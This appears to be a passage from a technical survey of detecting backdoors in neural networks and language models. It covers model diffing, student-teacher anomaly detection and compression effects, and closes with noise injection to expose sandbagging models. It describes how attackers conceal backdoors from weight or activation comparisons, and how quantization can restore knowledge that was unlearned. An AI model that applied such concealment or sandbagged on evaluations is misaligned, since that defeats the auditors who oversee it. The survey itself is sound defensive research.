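The scanner is less suited to triggers that have a meaning but no fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simple version of its first step on their Harry Potter chatbot, and only one of the 512 resulting texts, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. When they ranked all 512 texts by residual, this question came second. The first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. The two methods could therefore be combined by having the suspect model generate prompts and using the residual to select the interesting ones.

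*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar limit for a released scanner of this type, tested on 18 models whose hidden behavior appears whenever they perform a certain task. The scanner got the models to show the behavior but didn't extract any trigger-like strings, because there were none. On a public model with a real trigger string, it ranked the correct string first.

Extraction can also fail on fixed strings. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th out of 72,558. This test was cruder than the full scanner, which samples in more varied ways and checks what each candidate does.

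Other attempts to find meaningful triggers using a single model have had less success. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes searching for changes inside the model that produce the bad behavior, then interpreting them to work out the trigger. This method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has the suspect's exact base model can also compare the two models directly, without training either one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their activations on the first five tokens. They converted this average into words, and also added it to the suspect's activations to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning had taught. For a model trained on false facts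 about baking cakes, the words included "culinary".

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an automated investigator, which identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. However, these models had been trained on a narrow subject, and their new behavior mostly didn't depend on a trigger. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during fine-tuning, the investigator no longer succeeded reliably. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

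Minder and colleagues' method looks for differences on ordinary text, which activation-matched finetuning tries to remove. A backdoor that affects only triggered inputs should therefore be harder for it to find, while activation matching is designed for that case. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same set of backdoored models.

*Diff Mining* (2026) also uses unrelated text, but compares the two models' outputs instead of their activations. It lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. Even if the suspect model produces text about whales only when the trigger is present, fine-tuning may have made "whale" slightly more likely in all contexts.

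A third approach examines the weights directly. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and find the directions in which the change affects activations most. They record the normal range of activations along each direction, then flag any prompt whose activations fall outside it. In nine tests, this caught 93–100% of triggered prompts with a false alarm rate below 1%.

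They can also bound the false alarm rate. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, another ordinary prompt has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 ordinary prompts would lower the bound to 1%. The test works for triggers that are arbitrary strings, but only once somebody uses the trigger.

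Other weight comparisons look for the trigger before anyone uses it. Khilar's method can rank one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. But Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it with a backdoor that still works every time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three approaches on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They measured how high each method ranked a word that describes the hidden behavior. The table shows the results for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales. For the hidden versions, they altered the model to conceal the backdoor from one kind of comparison, but the backdoor still worked.

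| What the method compares | Rank of a whale word | Rank when hidden from activations and outputs | Rank when hidden from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 | 4–131 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101–261 |

The weight comparison here uses an improved way of turning directions into words, which put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. In one of those 11, the control model gave the same result, so it wasn't evidence of a backdoor. No method worked against both kinds of concealment, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using at least one from each side. They note that backdoor examples made up 20–50% of their fine-tuning data. In a real attack the share could be much smaller, and the legitimate changes could hide the signal.

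Comparing two models can also work when they don't share a base model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder, a network that describes two models' activations with one dictionary of features. Each feature is a pattern that ideally stands for a single concept. They reserved parts of the dictionary for features found in only one of the models. When they compared Qwen3-8B with a Llama chatbot, the part reserved for Qwen included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how much Qwen censored its answers. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model.

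These results are clearer than Haselhorst and colleagues' weak ones on censorship, although the models were different. Activation matching removes any difference that shows up in its benign prompts, so if those prompts included questions about Chinese politics, the comparison model could have learned the censorship too. A crosscoder keeps such differences and gives them their own features. But it needs far more data, here 100 million pairs of activations, and it produces a list of features rather than a trigger.

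The auditor has to test each candidate trigger, whichever method suggested it. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. A real trigger should change the answers, while a word that fine-tuning merely made familiar should have little effect on them.

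## Flagging unfamiliar inputs when nothing has been planted

Factories can find defective products with almost the same procedure as activation-matched finetuning, except that they trust the teacher and doubt the input.

*Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) proposed student–teacher anomaly detection. The teacher is a network trained on a large collection of everyday photos. The student learns to copy the teacher's features only on images of flawless products, so a large difference between their features on a new image suggests a defect.

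The method works without examples of defects, which are rare and hard to predict. The teacher doesn't have to be trained to recognize defects either, as long as it produces different features for a scratched surface and a smooth one.

### From an image patch to a score

Bergmann and colleagues trained a teacher by distilling a larger image classifier on random crops of ImageNet photos. The teacher computes 128 features for the square patch around every pixel. They then trained three students with the same design as the teacher but random initial weights.

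Let $y$ be the teacher's features for a patch, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the training images. The students' target is $t = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, calculated separately for each feature. If student $i$ predicts $s_i$, its training loss is the average squared distance over all $N$ patches:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{patches}} \lVert s_i - t\rVert_2^2$$

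For a new patch, the detector computes two numbers from the $M$ students and their average prediction $\bar{s}$:

$$e = \lVert \bar{s} - t\rVert_2^2 \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert s_i\rVert_2^2 - \lVert\bar{s}\rVert_2^2$$

The error $e$ is the students' disagreement with the teacher, and the variance $v$ is their disagreement with each other. Students with different initial weights should agree on familiar patches, where they all learned the same targets, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

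Here is a made-up example with two features instead of 128. Their means are 4 and 10, and their standard deviations are 2 and 5.

| | Clean patch | Scratched patch |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's features | (6, 5) | (10, 20) |
| Target after rescaling | (1, −1) | (3, 2) |
| First student's prediction | (0.9, −1.0) | (1.0, −0.5) |
| Second student's prediction | (1.0, −0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Third student's prediction | (1.1, −0.9) | (1.6, 0.2) |
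| Average prediction | (1.0, −0.9) | (1.0, 0.1) |
| Error $e$ | 0.01 | 7.61 |
| Variance $v$ | 0.013 | 0.447 |

If the clean patch came from a training image, the first student's loss on it would be 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. Scratched patches never appear in training, so the loss never trains the students to match the teacher's features on them.

The detector converts $e$ and $v$ to z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation of each on a separate set of normal images, and adds them. If $e$ has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on those images, and $v$ has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the clean patch scores −1.6 and the scratched patch scores 118. Scoring the patch around every pixel produces a map that shows where the defect is.

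The best patch size depends on the defect. A tiny scratch barely changes the features of a large patch, so the students can still predict them, while a missing label may not be noticeable in a small patch. Bergmann and colleagues therefore averaged the scores from patches 17, 33 and 65 pixels wide.

They tested the method on MVTec AD, a set of photos of 15 kinds of object and surface, such as screws, pills and carpet. They measured how well the flagged regions overlap the real defects, with 1 as a perfect score. The students scored 0.857 with the largest patches alone and 0.914 with all three sizes. The best alternative they tried with the largest patches, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), scored 0.790.

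### Reverse distillation and EfficientAD

The early students were worse at deciding whether an image contained any defect. In *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, Deng and Li (2022) report that Bergmann and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 87.7% on MVTec AD overall but only 54.9% on screws, which is close to guessing. Their own method, reverse distillation, scored 98.5% overall and 97.0% on screws.

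In reverse distillation, the student receives a compact code instead of the image. The teacher computes features of the image at three depths, a bottleneck compresses them into the code, and the student learns to reconstruct the teacher's features from it. The student starts with the deepest features, which describe the overall structure, and works back to edges and textures.

At each location, the residual compares the directions of the two models' features, as Haselhorst and colleagues' score does for prompts. Training minimizes the average residual over normal images. At test time, the detector adds up the residuals from the three depths at each location and uses the highest sum as the image's score, because an average would dilute a small defect.

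*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) was designed for speed, since a warning that a metal object is about to enter a combine harvester is useless if it comes too late. Its teacher and student have only four convolutional layers each, and the whole detector takes about two milliseconds per image.

EfficientAD also looks for logical anomalies, in which every part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong. In one example, a single cable should join two connectors, but the photo shows two cables. The student processes patches 33 pixels wide, and each patch looks normal. EfficientAD therefore adds an autoencoder, which compresses the whole image into 64 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the teacher's features from them. The autoencoder has only learned to do this for images with one cable, so its reconstruction fails when there are two.

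The autoencoder also blurs fine patterns in normal images, so comparing its output with the teacher's would cause false alarms. To avoid this, the student also learns to predict the autoencoder's output, including the blur, and the detector compares that prediction with the actual output. Both blur the same details on a normal image, but they differ on the image with two cables because the student processes only small patches and can't predict how the autoencoder will fail.

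### Results in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have now almost solved MVTec AD, but they do much worse on newer benchmarks. *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compares methods that use one model for all the products in a benchmark. Using one model is harder than training a separate model for each product, and it lowers reverse distillation's AUROC on MVTec AD from 98.5% to 94.6%. In the table, CRR is the paper's own method. Dinomaly is a later method than reverse distillation that also has a student reconstruct features, but with a stronger teacher and a deliberately noisy bottleneck.

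| Benchmark | Products | Reverse distillation | Dinomaly | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 objects and surfaces | 94.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| VisA | 12 objects | 92.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Real-IAD | 30 objects | 82.4% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| HSS-IAD | Metal and magnetic parts from real factories | 69.2% | 77.7% | 80.4% |

On HSS-IAD, the best of these methods scores a defective part higher than a good one only about four times in five. Many of the defects resemble ordinary machining marks.

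Logical anomalies are also still difficult to detect. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (Park, Seo and Kim, 2025) had the best result in its own comparison on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark that includes such anomalies, with an AUROC of 86.1%.

High scores on MVTec AD partly reflect its aligned objects and plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of the dataset with random textures as backgrounds. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points on it, and their ranking sometimes changed.

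A student and teacher may also do worse than a different kind of detector. *Efficient Patch Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling* (Hossain and Ananta, 2026) compared a diffusion model with a variant of EfficientAD trained on maps of 700 normal semiconductor wafers. The diffusion model adds noise to a map, removes the noise, and measures how much the map has changed. The AUROC was 98.0% for EfficientAD, 99.3% for the diffusion model and 99.85% for the two combined.

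The gap was much wider at strict thresholds. At a false alarm rate near zero, EfficientAD caught about 73% of defective wafers, the diffusion model 94% and the combination 97%. The test set had only 150 normal wafers, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2%.

### Students that copy too well

A student trained only on normal images sometimes matches the teacher on defects too, so the residual disappears. *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information* (2025) calls this overgeneralization. Deng and Li attribute it to students that have the same design as the teacher and process the same image in the same way. Such a student can learn a general way to compute the teacher's features that also works on scratches.

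Reverse distillation has a similar problem. The student takes the teacher's features as input, so it can learn to pass them through unchanged, whether or not they are normal. Wang and colleagues call this identity mapping. It may also explain why, in the brief trial, feeding the suspect's activations to each layer of the comparison model weakened the signal from a backdoor.

Batzner and colleagues found that training the student on more normal images can make the detector less accurate, because the student can also get better at imitating the teacher on anomalies. But a student trained on too few images doesn't learn how much normal products vary, which causes false alarms.

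A narrow bottleneck between teacher and student should discard the details of a defect before they reach the student. Deng and Li tested this by changing only the bottleneck. With a fixed, pretrained block there, the AUROC on MVTec AD was 96.0%. Training the block to compress normal images raised the AUROC to 97.9%, and giving the block features from several depths raised it further to 98.5%.

A related method hides part of the bottleneck's input, so the student has to infer the missing features from the surrounding ones. On Real-IAD, this raised Wang and colleagues' AUROC only from 89.3% to 89.6%.

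**Artificial defects.** Wang and colleagues got a larger improvement by pasting artificial defects onto normal images and training the student to produce the features of the undamaged image. This change alone raised the AUROC to 91.0%. It trains the student to disagree with the teacher on defects instead of leaving that disagreement to chance. The approach presumably works less well on defects that look nothing like the artificial ones.

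**Penalties on outside images.** EfficientAD discourages overgeneralization in two ways. First, the student trains only on the 0.1% of feature values that it currently predicts worst, so it spends little effort on copying what it already knows. Second, at each training step it also receives a random ImageNet photo $P$, and the loss includes the average square of its $K$ output values on that photo:

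$$L = L_{\text{hard}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} S_k(P)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{hard}}$ is the loss on the hardest feature values. The second term pushes the student's outputs toward zero on photos that don't show the product. The teacher's outputs aren't zero on those photos, so the two models disagree. Batzner and colleagues report that their training loss substantially improves detection without slowing the detector.

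Someone with no suitable outside photos can make substitutes from normal data. Hossain and Ananta created impossible wafers by shuffling the channels of their wafer maps, which separately mark blank areas, working chips and broken chips. They then penalized the student for producing *small* outputs on these wafers. All their EfficientAD results reported above used this penalty, so those results don't show how much it helped.

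A bottleneck works well for detecting small defects, but it can discard the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar kind of object. Park and colleagues therefore use two students. One reconstructs local features through a bottleneck, as in Dinomaly. The other processes the whole image and learns to copy only the teacher's class tokens, which are vectors that summarize the image at each layer. This second student has much less to imitate than if it had to copy features for every patch, which should make identity mapping less likely.

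The table shows AUROCs on MVTec AD, where the anomalies are defects, and on CIFAR-10, where five classes were normal and the other five anomalous.

| Students used | MVTec AD | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local features only | 99.6% | 71.0% |
| Image summaries only | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Both | 99.7% | 97.8% |

On each benchmark, the pair did about as well as the better of the two students alone, so the user doesn't have to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect.

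None of these remedies guarantees that the training images are normal. According to *Isolating to Harness* (2025), a student has trouble learning from varied defects in the training set, but it may learn to copy a defect that keeps recurring. For example, a machine that scratches every tenth product in the same place would produce a recurring defect.

Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, designed a method for such contaminated training sets. It has three stages:

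1. Store the teacher's features for all training patches, and draw 100 random samples of 10% each. Score every patch by its average distance to the nearest stored patch in each sample. A rare defect often has no close match in a small sample, so it gets a high score.
2. Train a student so that its residual reproduces these scores.
3. Continue training the student to match the teacher, but only on images with low scores. Start with the lower half and gradually admit more.

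The AUROC on MVTec AD was still 99.2% when 40% of the training images contained defects. Those images were also in the test set, which if anything made the test harder, since the student could have learned to match the teacher on them. The method does assume that most training images are normal.

### A small student that kept up

Deng and Li accept that making the student smaller reduces overgeneralization somewhat, but argue that a weak student also detects and locates defects less precisely. In a particle physics experiment, even a tiny student could imitate its teacher on inputs it had not been trained on.

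The Large Hadron Collider produces up to 40 million collisions per second, and its first filter has about a microsecond to select which ones to keep. Physicists want that filter to keep unusual collisions, even if no existing theory predicts them. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (Abson, Canelli and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher on 2.8 million simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The teacher estimates how probable a collision is and gives improbable ones a high anomaly score.

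The teacher is much too large for the filter, so they trained a student to predict its score. The student has 7,937 parameters, about 325 times fewer, and it trained only on Standard Model collisions. They then tested both on four kinds of hypothetical particle decay that neither had seen in training:

| Signal | Teacher's AUROC | Student's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Neutral particle decaying to four leptons | 90.8% | 90.7% |
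| Neutral particle decaying to two tau leptons | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Charged particle decaying to a tau lepton and a neutrino | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The difference between the two models' scores on individual collisions was also mostly close to zero, for ordinary collisions and for all four signals. An alarm based on that difference would therefore have missed most of the new particles, even though each model's own score was a useful detector.

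The alarm might still have caught a few signals. Large differences between the original model and the student were more common for signals than for ordinary collisions, mostly because the student scored some highly anomalous collisions too low. Abson and colleagues wanted a faithful copy, so they didn't test the difference as a detector.

The task probably made it easy for the student to overgeneralize. The student had to learn only one number per collision, while students used for factory inspection learn hundreds of features per image patch. Ordinary collisions also have a wide range of scores, so its training data included many high scores. It also trained on 2.8 million examples, compared with an average of about 240 images per product in MVTec AD.

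In a second study, shrinking the student did create disagreement, but how much depended on the type of anomaly. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers and students on images of particle jets from quarks and gluons, and treated jets from W bosons, Z bosons and top quarks as anomalies. The larger students detected all three about as well as the teacher. In one comparison, the smallest student was much worse than its teacher on W bosons, slightly worse on Z bosons and better on top quarks. Pooling the three signals hid these differences.

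### Do simpler methods work as well?

A student is worth training only if it recognizes unfamiliar inputs better than simpler methods do. One such method stores the teacher's features for normal images and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored example. Bergmann and colleagues compared the students with this method on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The students' AUROC was 82.0% and the nearest-neighbor method's was 81.9%. On handwritten digits, the students did slightly better, 99.4% to 97.5%.

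The students' lead was much larger on MVTec AD, where their overlap score with the largest patches was 0.857, compared with 0.640 for the nearest-neighbor method. But the nearest-neighbor method stored only 5,000 feature vectors. PatchCore, a later method that chooses its stored patches more carefully, has an AUROC of 99.2% in Park and colleagues' comparison, against 98.4% for reverse distillation. Both of these methods use a separate model for each product.

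Park and colleagues' two students beat a nearest-neighbor method on photos when half the classes were normal, with an AUROC of 97.8% against 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 92.3% against 87.0% on CIFAR-100. On small grayscale images of clothing, the two methods were practically tied, at 88.3% and 88.2%.

Some of the advantage on photos may come from the teacher rather than the students. Park and colleagues used DINOv2, a strong general-purpose image network, as their teacher. When they also used it as the teacher for reverse distillation, that method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.7% to 74.7%. The same change raised the AUROC of Transformaly, an older method that combines a student with the teacher's features, from 93.6% to 98.2%, slightly above that of their own method.

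If the model in use is a classifier, checking its own confidence takes even less compute, because it doesn't need a second model. Khan and Tiwari's results with their shortened classifier allow a rough comparison, though they didn't design the experiment to test anomaly detection. Flagging answers that had only a small lead over the runner-up would have caught 59% of the unfamiliar questions, while flagging disagreement with the distilled student would have caught 45%. The confidence check would also have raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

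Hard but ordinary inputs can also set off either alarm. Confidence would be a poor way to detect backdoors, though, because a successful trigger often makes the classifier very confident in the planted answer.

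## What pruning and quantization make a model forget

Compressing the suspect model is the easiest way to get a comparison model, since it requires no training and little or no data. But the compressed copy helps only if it loses the backdoor before its ability to handle ordinary inputs, and most of the evidence suggests the opposite.

### Images that pruning affects most

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for images on which pruned and unpruned classifiers disagree. They pruned by gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training, and trained 30 classifiers at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning. They called a test image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common answer from the pruned group differed from the most common answer from the unpruned group. Using the most common of 30 answers reduces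 the effect of chance in a single training run. The test doesn't require correct labels.

On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common answer on 10.27% of test images. These images were already hard for the unpruned model, which got 39.81% of them right, compared with 76.75% of all test images.

To find out what made them hard, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected:

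| What people noticed | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, or the image doesn't show enough to choose it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| An object that closely resembles another class | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| A cartoon, painting or sculpture of the object | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Many of these images have no single correct label. If a photo shows a canoe and a paddle, a classifier may give the two labels nearly equal probabilities, and a small change to its weights can reverse their order.

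A detector based on such a copy would therefore mostly flag hard but ordinary inputs. With 10 triggers per 100,000 images, only about one in 1,000 flagged images would contain a trigger.

Milder compression affected fewer images, but it's unclear how much of the effect came from compression. Pruning 30% of the weights changed the most common answer on 3.6% of images. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly alters them, changed it on 4.0%. Hooker and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each kind of compression, so most of that 4.0% probably came from differences between training runs. A user who compresses the suspect model directly avoids these differences, because both models come from the same run.

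Disagreement with a pruned copy might still help find some anomalous inputs. When Hooker and colleagues added grainy noise to images, classifiers with 90% of their weights removed lost about 40% more accuracy, in relative terms, than unpruned ones. When the brightness changed instead, the gap was only about 8%.

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text, again with 30 training runs per setting. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Removing half the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, changed the most common answer on 5% to 26% of sentence pairs, depending on the pruning method. Across four datasets, the affected texts tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. A few were easy, though, such as a pair where the pruned models most often answered that a woman painting a mural contradicts "There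 is a woman painting."

### Does compression remove rare knowledge first?

Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning does the most damage on unusual images. In language models, Tropeano and colleagues found affected texts in both rare and common classes, with the most frequent classes as the main exception. Results from language models therefore don't support the idea that compression generally removes rare knowledge first. If it did, a backdoor might be among the first things lost, since its trigger almost never appears in use.

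*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) measures how 11 compression methods affect factual knowledge in three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It divides each compressed model's accuracy by the original's, separately for well-known and obscure facts. For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on well-known facts and from 20% to 18% on obscure ones, the copy has retained 80% of the original's accuracy on well-known facts and 90% on obscure ones.

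Under moderate compression, the models retained similar shares of well-known and lesser-known facts. Stronger compression tended to make them forget relatively more of the well-known ones, although this varied between models and methods. The compressed models also often remained confident in answers that had become wrong, so ignoring cases where the copy is unsure won't eliminate the false alarms that forgetting causes.

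The effects on social groups are just as irregular. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that quantization generally doesn't amplify stereotypes across subgroups, but that its effects can vary unpredictably between models. Wu, Semenova and colleagues found that an overall bias score can stay stable while bias changes in opposite directions for different groups. A detector could therefore raise more false alarms on questions about one group than another, even if its overall false alarm rate looks acceptable.

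Comparing the two models' finished answers would make the noise much worse. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), most quantized models diverged from the original model's wording less than a quarter of the way into the response. Giving both models the same text, as Felicio did, avoids this problem.

### Backdoors that survive compression

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 to target backdoors specifically. They assumed that a backdoor depends on neurons that clean images don't activate, so the defender runs clean images through the classifier, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes what is left. If the backdoor uses neurons that clean images also activate, pruning leaves it in place.

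Fine-pruning has a mixed record. In Xie and colleagues' tests, disagreement with a fine-pruned copy detected triggers only slightly better than chance on average, and far worse than chance on some attacks. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whole models using the same assumption, that a backdoor relies on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. They flagged any classifier in which more than 0.1% of neurons were dormant on clean images, and missed the backdoor in both classifiers they tried. This is weak evidence about fine-pruning as a repair, since they didn't prune anything, but it suggests that a backdoor doesn't need many dormant neurons.

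Pandey and Ye's main experiment was on quantization. They put a white square, three pixels wide, in the corner of 10% of the training images and relabeled those images as the attacker's class. They then quantized the finished classifiers:

| Images | Measure | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
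| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | Attack success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The 4-bit CIFAR-10 copy would be a bad comparison model because it disagrees with the original more often on clean images than on triggered ones. Its accuracy is 38 points lower than the original's, so the two must disagree on at least 38% of clean images. On triggered images, both give the attacker's answer at least 90.8% of the time, so they disagree on at most 9.2%. A user who rejected every image on which the two disagree would lose more than a third of the clean images and still accept over 90% of the triggered ones.

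Users would rarely see the backdoor's trigger, but it was common during training. It appeared in 10% of the training images, as often as each of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. It also looked the same every time and always came with the same label, which makes it much easier to learn than a class such as cats. Attackers who poison far fewer images might produce more fragile backdoors, but Pandey and Ye tested only this attack.

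The 8-bit results are less informative than they look, because the 8-bit copies were probably almost identical to the originals. The PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used normally quantizes only a network's fully connected layers, and their type of network has just one, at the end. This would explain why none of the percentages changed.

This also matters for their claim that 8-bit quantization defeats existing backdoor detectors. Of five detectors, only Neural Cleanse found the backdoors in the 32-bit models. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class, and it flags classes where this change is unusually small. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the size of the change was 215.6 for the attacker's class and typically about 282 for the others. In the 8-bit copy, it was 27.9 for every class.

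Pandey and Ye say this happens because rounded weights give the search too little guidance. But the results were identical for all ten classes, which suggests that the search may have received no guidance at all. That would be a limit of the software more than of the detector. On the 4-bit copies, where the software didn't have this limit, Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor for GTSRB but not for CIFAR-10. Pandey and Ye recommend running the detector before quantizing, which avoids the problem whatever its cause but doesn't help with backdoors that only become active after compression.

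### Are triggers too confident to flip?

One explanation for these results is that a trigger makes the model very confident, and small weight changes rarely reverse confident decisions. Felicio's theorem supports the second claim. If the suspect model gives a planted answer nearly 100% probability, compression would have to move almost half of the total probability to change that answer, and it typically moves far less.

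Even Blagojevich and Sunderland's noisiest 4-bit copy hardly ever changed a confident answer. If triggered inputs behave like other confident decisions, it would disagree with the original model on about one triggered input in 1,600, and far more often on ordinary inputs.

This explains mild compression better than severe compression. Classifiers like Pandey and Ye's are usually very confident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too, yet the 4-bit copy lost 42% of its clean accuracy and only 9% of its attack success. Images with the trigger may have a larger logit lead that barely shows in the probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a lead of 15 gives almost 100%, but the larger lead can withstand a much larger disturbance. A simpler possibility is that the damaged copy chose the attacker's class too often on all images, which would inflate its attack success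 rate.

The results on factual knowledge also fit poorly with this explanation, because well-known facts suffered relatively more under strong compression, even though a model is presumably most confident about them. Overall attack success rates can't show whether compression reverses the smallest leads first. A direct test would record the suspect model's lead on each triggered input and check which leads compression reverses.

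### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Compression exposes some hidden behavior. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove specific knowledge from a language model, such as the text of a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing the model restores much of this knowledge.

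One study applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods were also designed to preserve the model's other abilities. After unlearning with those four, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

One test measured how closely a model's continuation of a passage from the novels matched the real text. The original model scored 99.8. One unlearning method lowered the score to 13.0, but quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 when quantized to 4 bits without unlearning, so the unlearned copy had recovered most of what a 4-bit model could reproduce. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits gave 12.4, about the same as before quantization.

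Rounding explains the difference. Unlearning makes very small changes to the weights to preserve the model's other abilities. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.337 to 0.329. If the available 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, the old and new weights both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. The 8-bit values are 16 times closer together, so the two weights round to 0.3375 and 0.33125, and most of the change survives.

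According to *QUAIL* (2026), the failure occurs when unlearning changes most weights by less than half the distance between neighboring quantized values, so that the quantized unlearned model behaves much like the quantized original. This is a rule of thumb, because even a tiny change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries and each moves by a tenth of the distance between them, about one in ten will round to a different value.

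An auditor can check a model for unlearning by comparing it with its own 4-bit copy. If the two disagree on questions about Harry Potter, someone may have tried to remove that knowledge. This is close to comparing the model with its version from before unlearning, which the auditor usually doesn't have.

The same reasoning suggests that 4-bit quantization could remove a backdoor that an attacker added to a finished model through very small weight changes. Pandey and Ye's backdoor was trained into the classifier from the start, so there was no clean model for the rounding to restore. How much the attacker changed the weights may therefore matter more than how rare the trigger is.

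An uploader can prevent the recovery by making larger changes. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most involved in the targeted knowledge. With one unlearning method, the quantized copy's score for reproducing the novels fell from 66.0 to 0. But the results were unstable, and with another method the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *KUDA* (2026), a later unlearning method, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. Agreement between the suspect and its quantized copy is therefore poor evidence that nobody removed knowledge from the suspect.

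### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

Random noise should make a model worse at a test, so an improvement is suspicious. If a model is sandbagging, noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it destroys the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Measure the suspect's accuracy $b$ on a benchmark.
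2. Add random numbers from a bell curve to its weights and measure again. Repeat this with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001.
3. Do the whole sweep five times with different random numbers, and take the highest accuracy $m$.
4. Compute the improvement ratio $m/b$.

Across the models and benchmarks they tested, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models prompted to do badly. It was also high, at 3.12 and 5.00, for two password-locked models, which were fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

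These ratios exaggerate how much ability the noise revealed. The largest possible ratio is 1.11 for a model that starts at 90% accuracy and about 11 for one that starts at 9%. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers also scores below chance, so noise that makes it guess at random will raise its accuracy. The ratio of 10.29 implies a starting accuracy below 10% on a test where most questions have four options, so random guessing alone would have given a ratio above 2.5.

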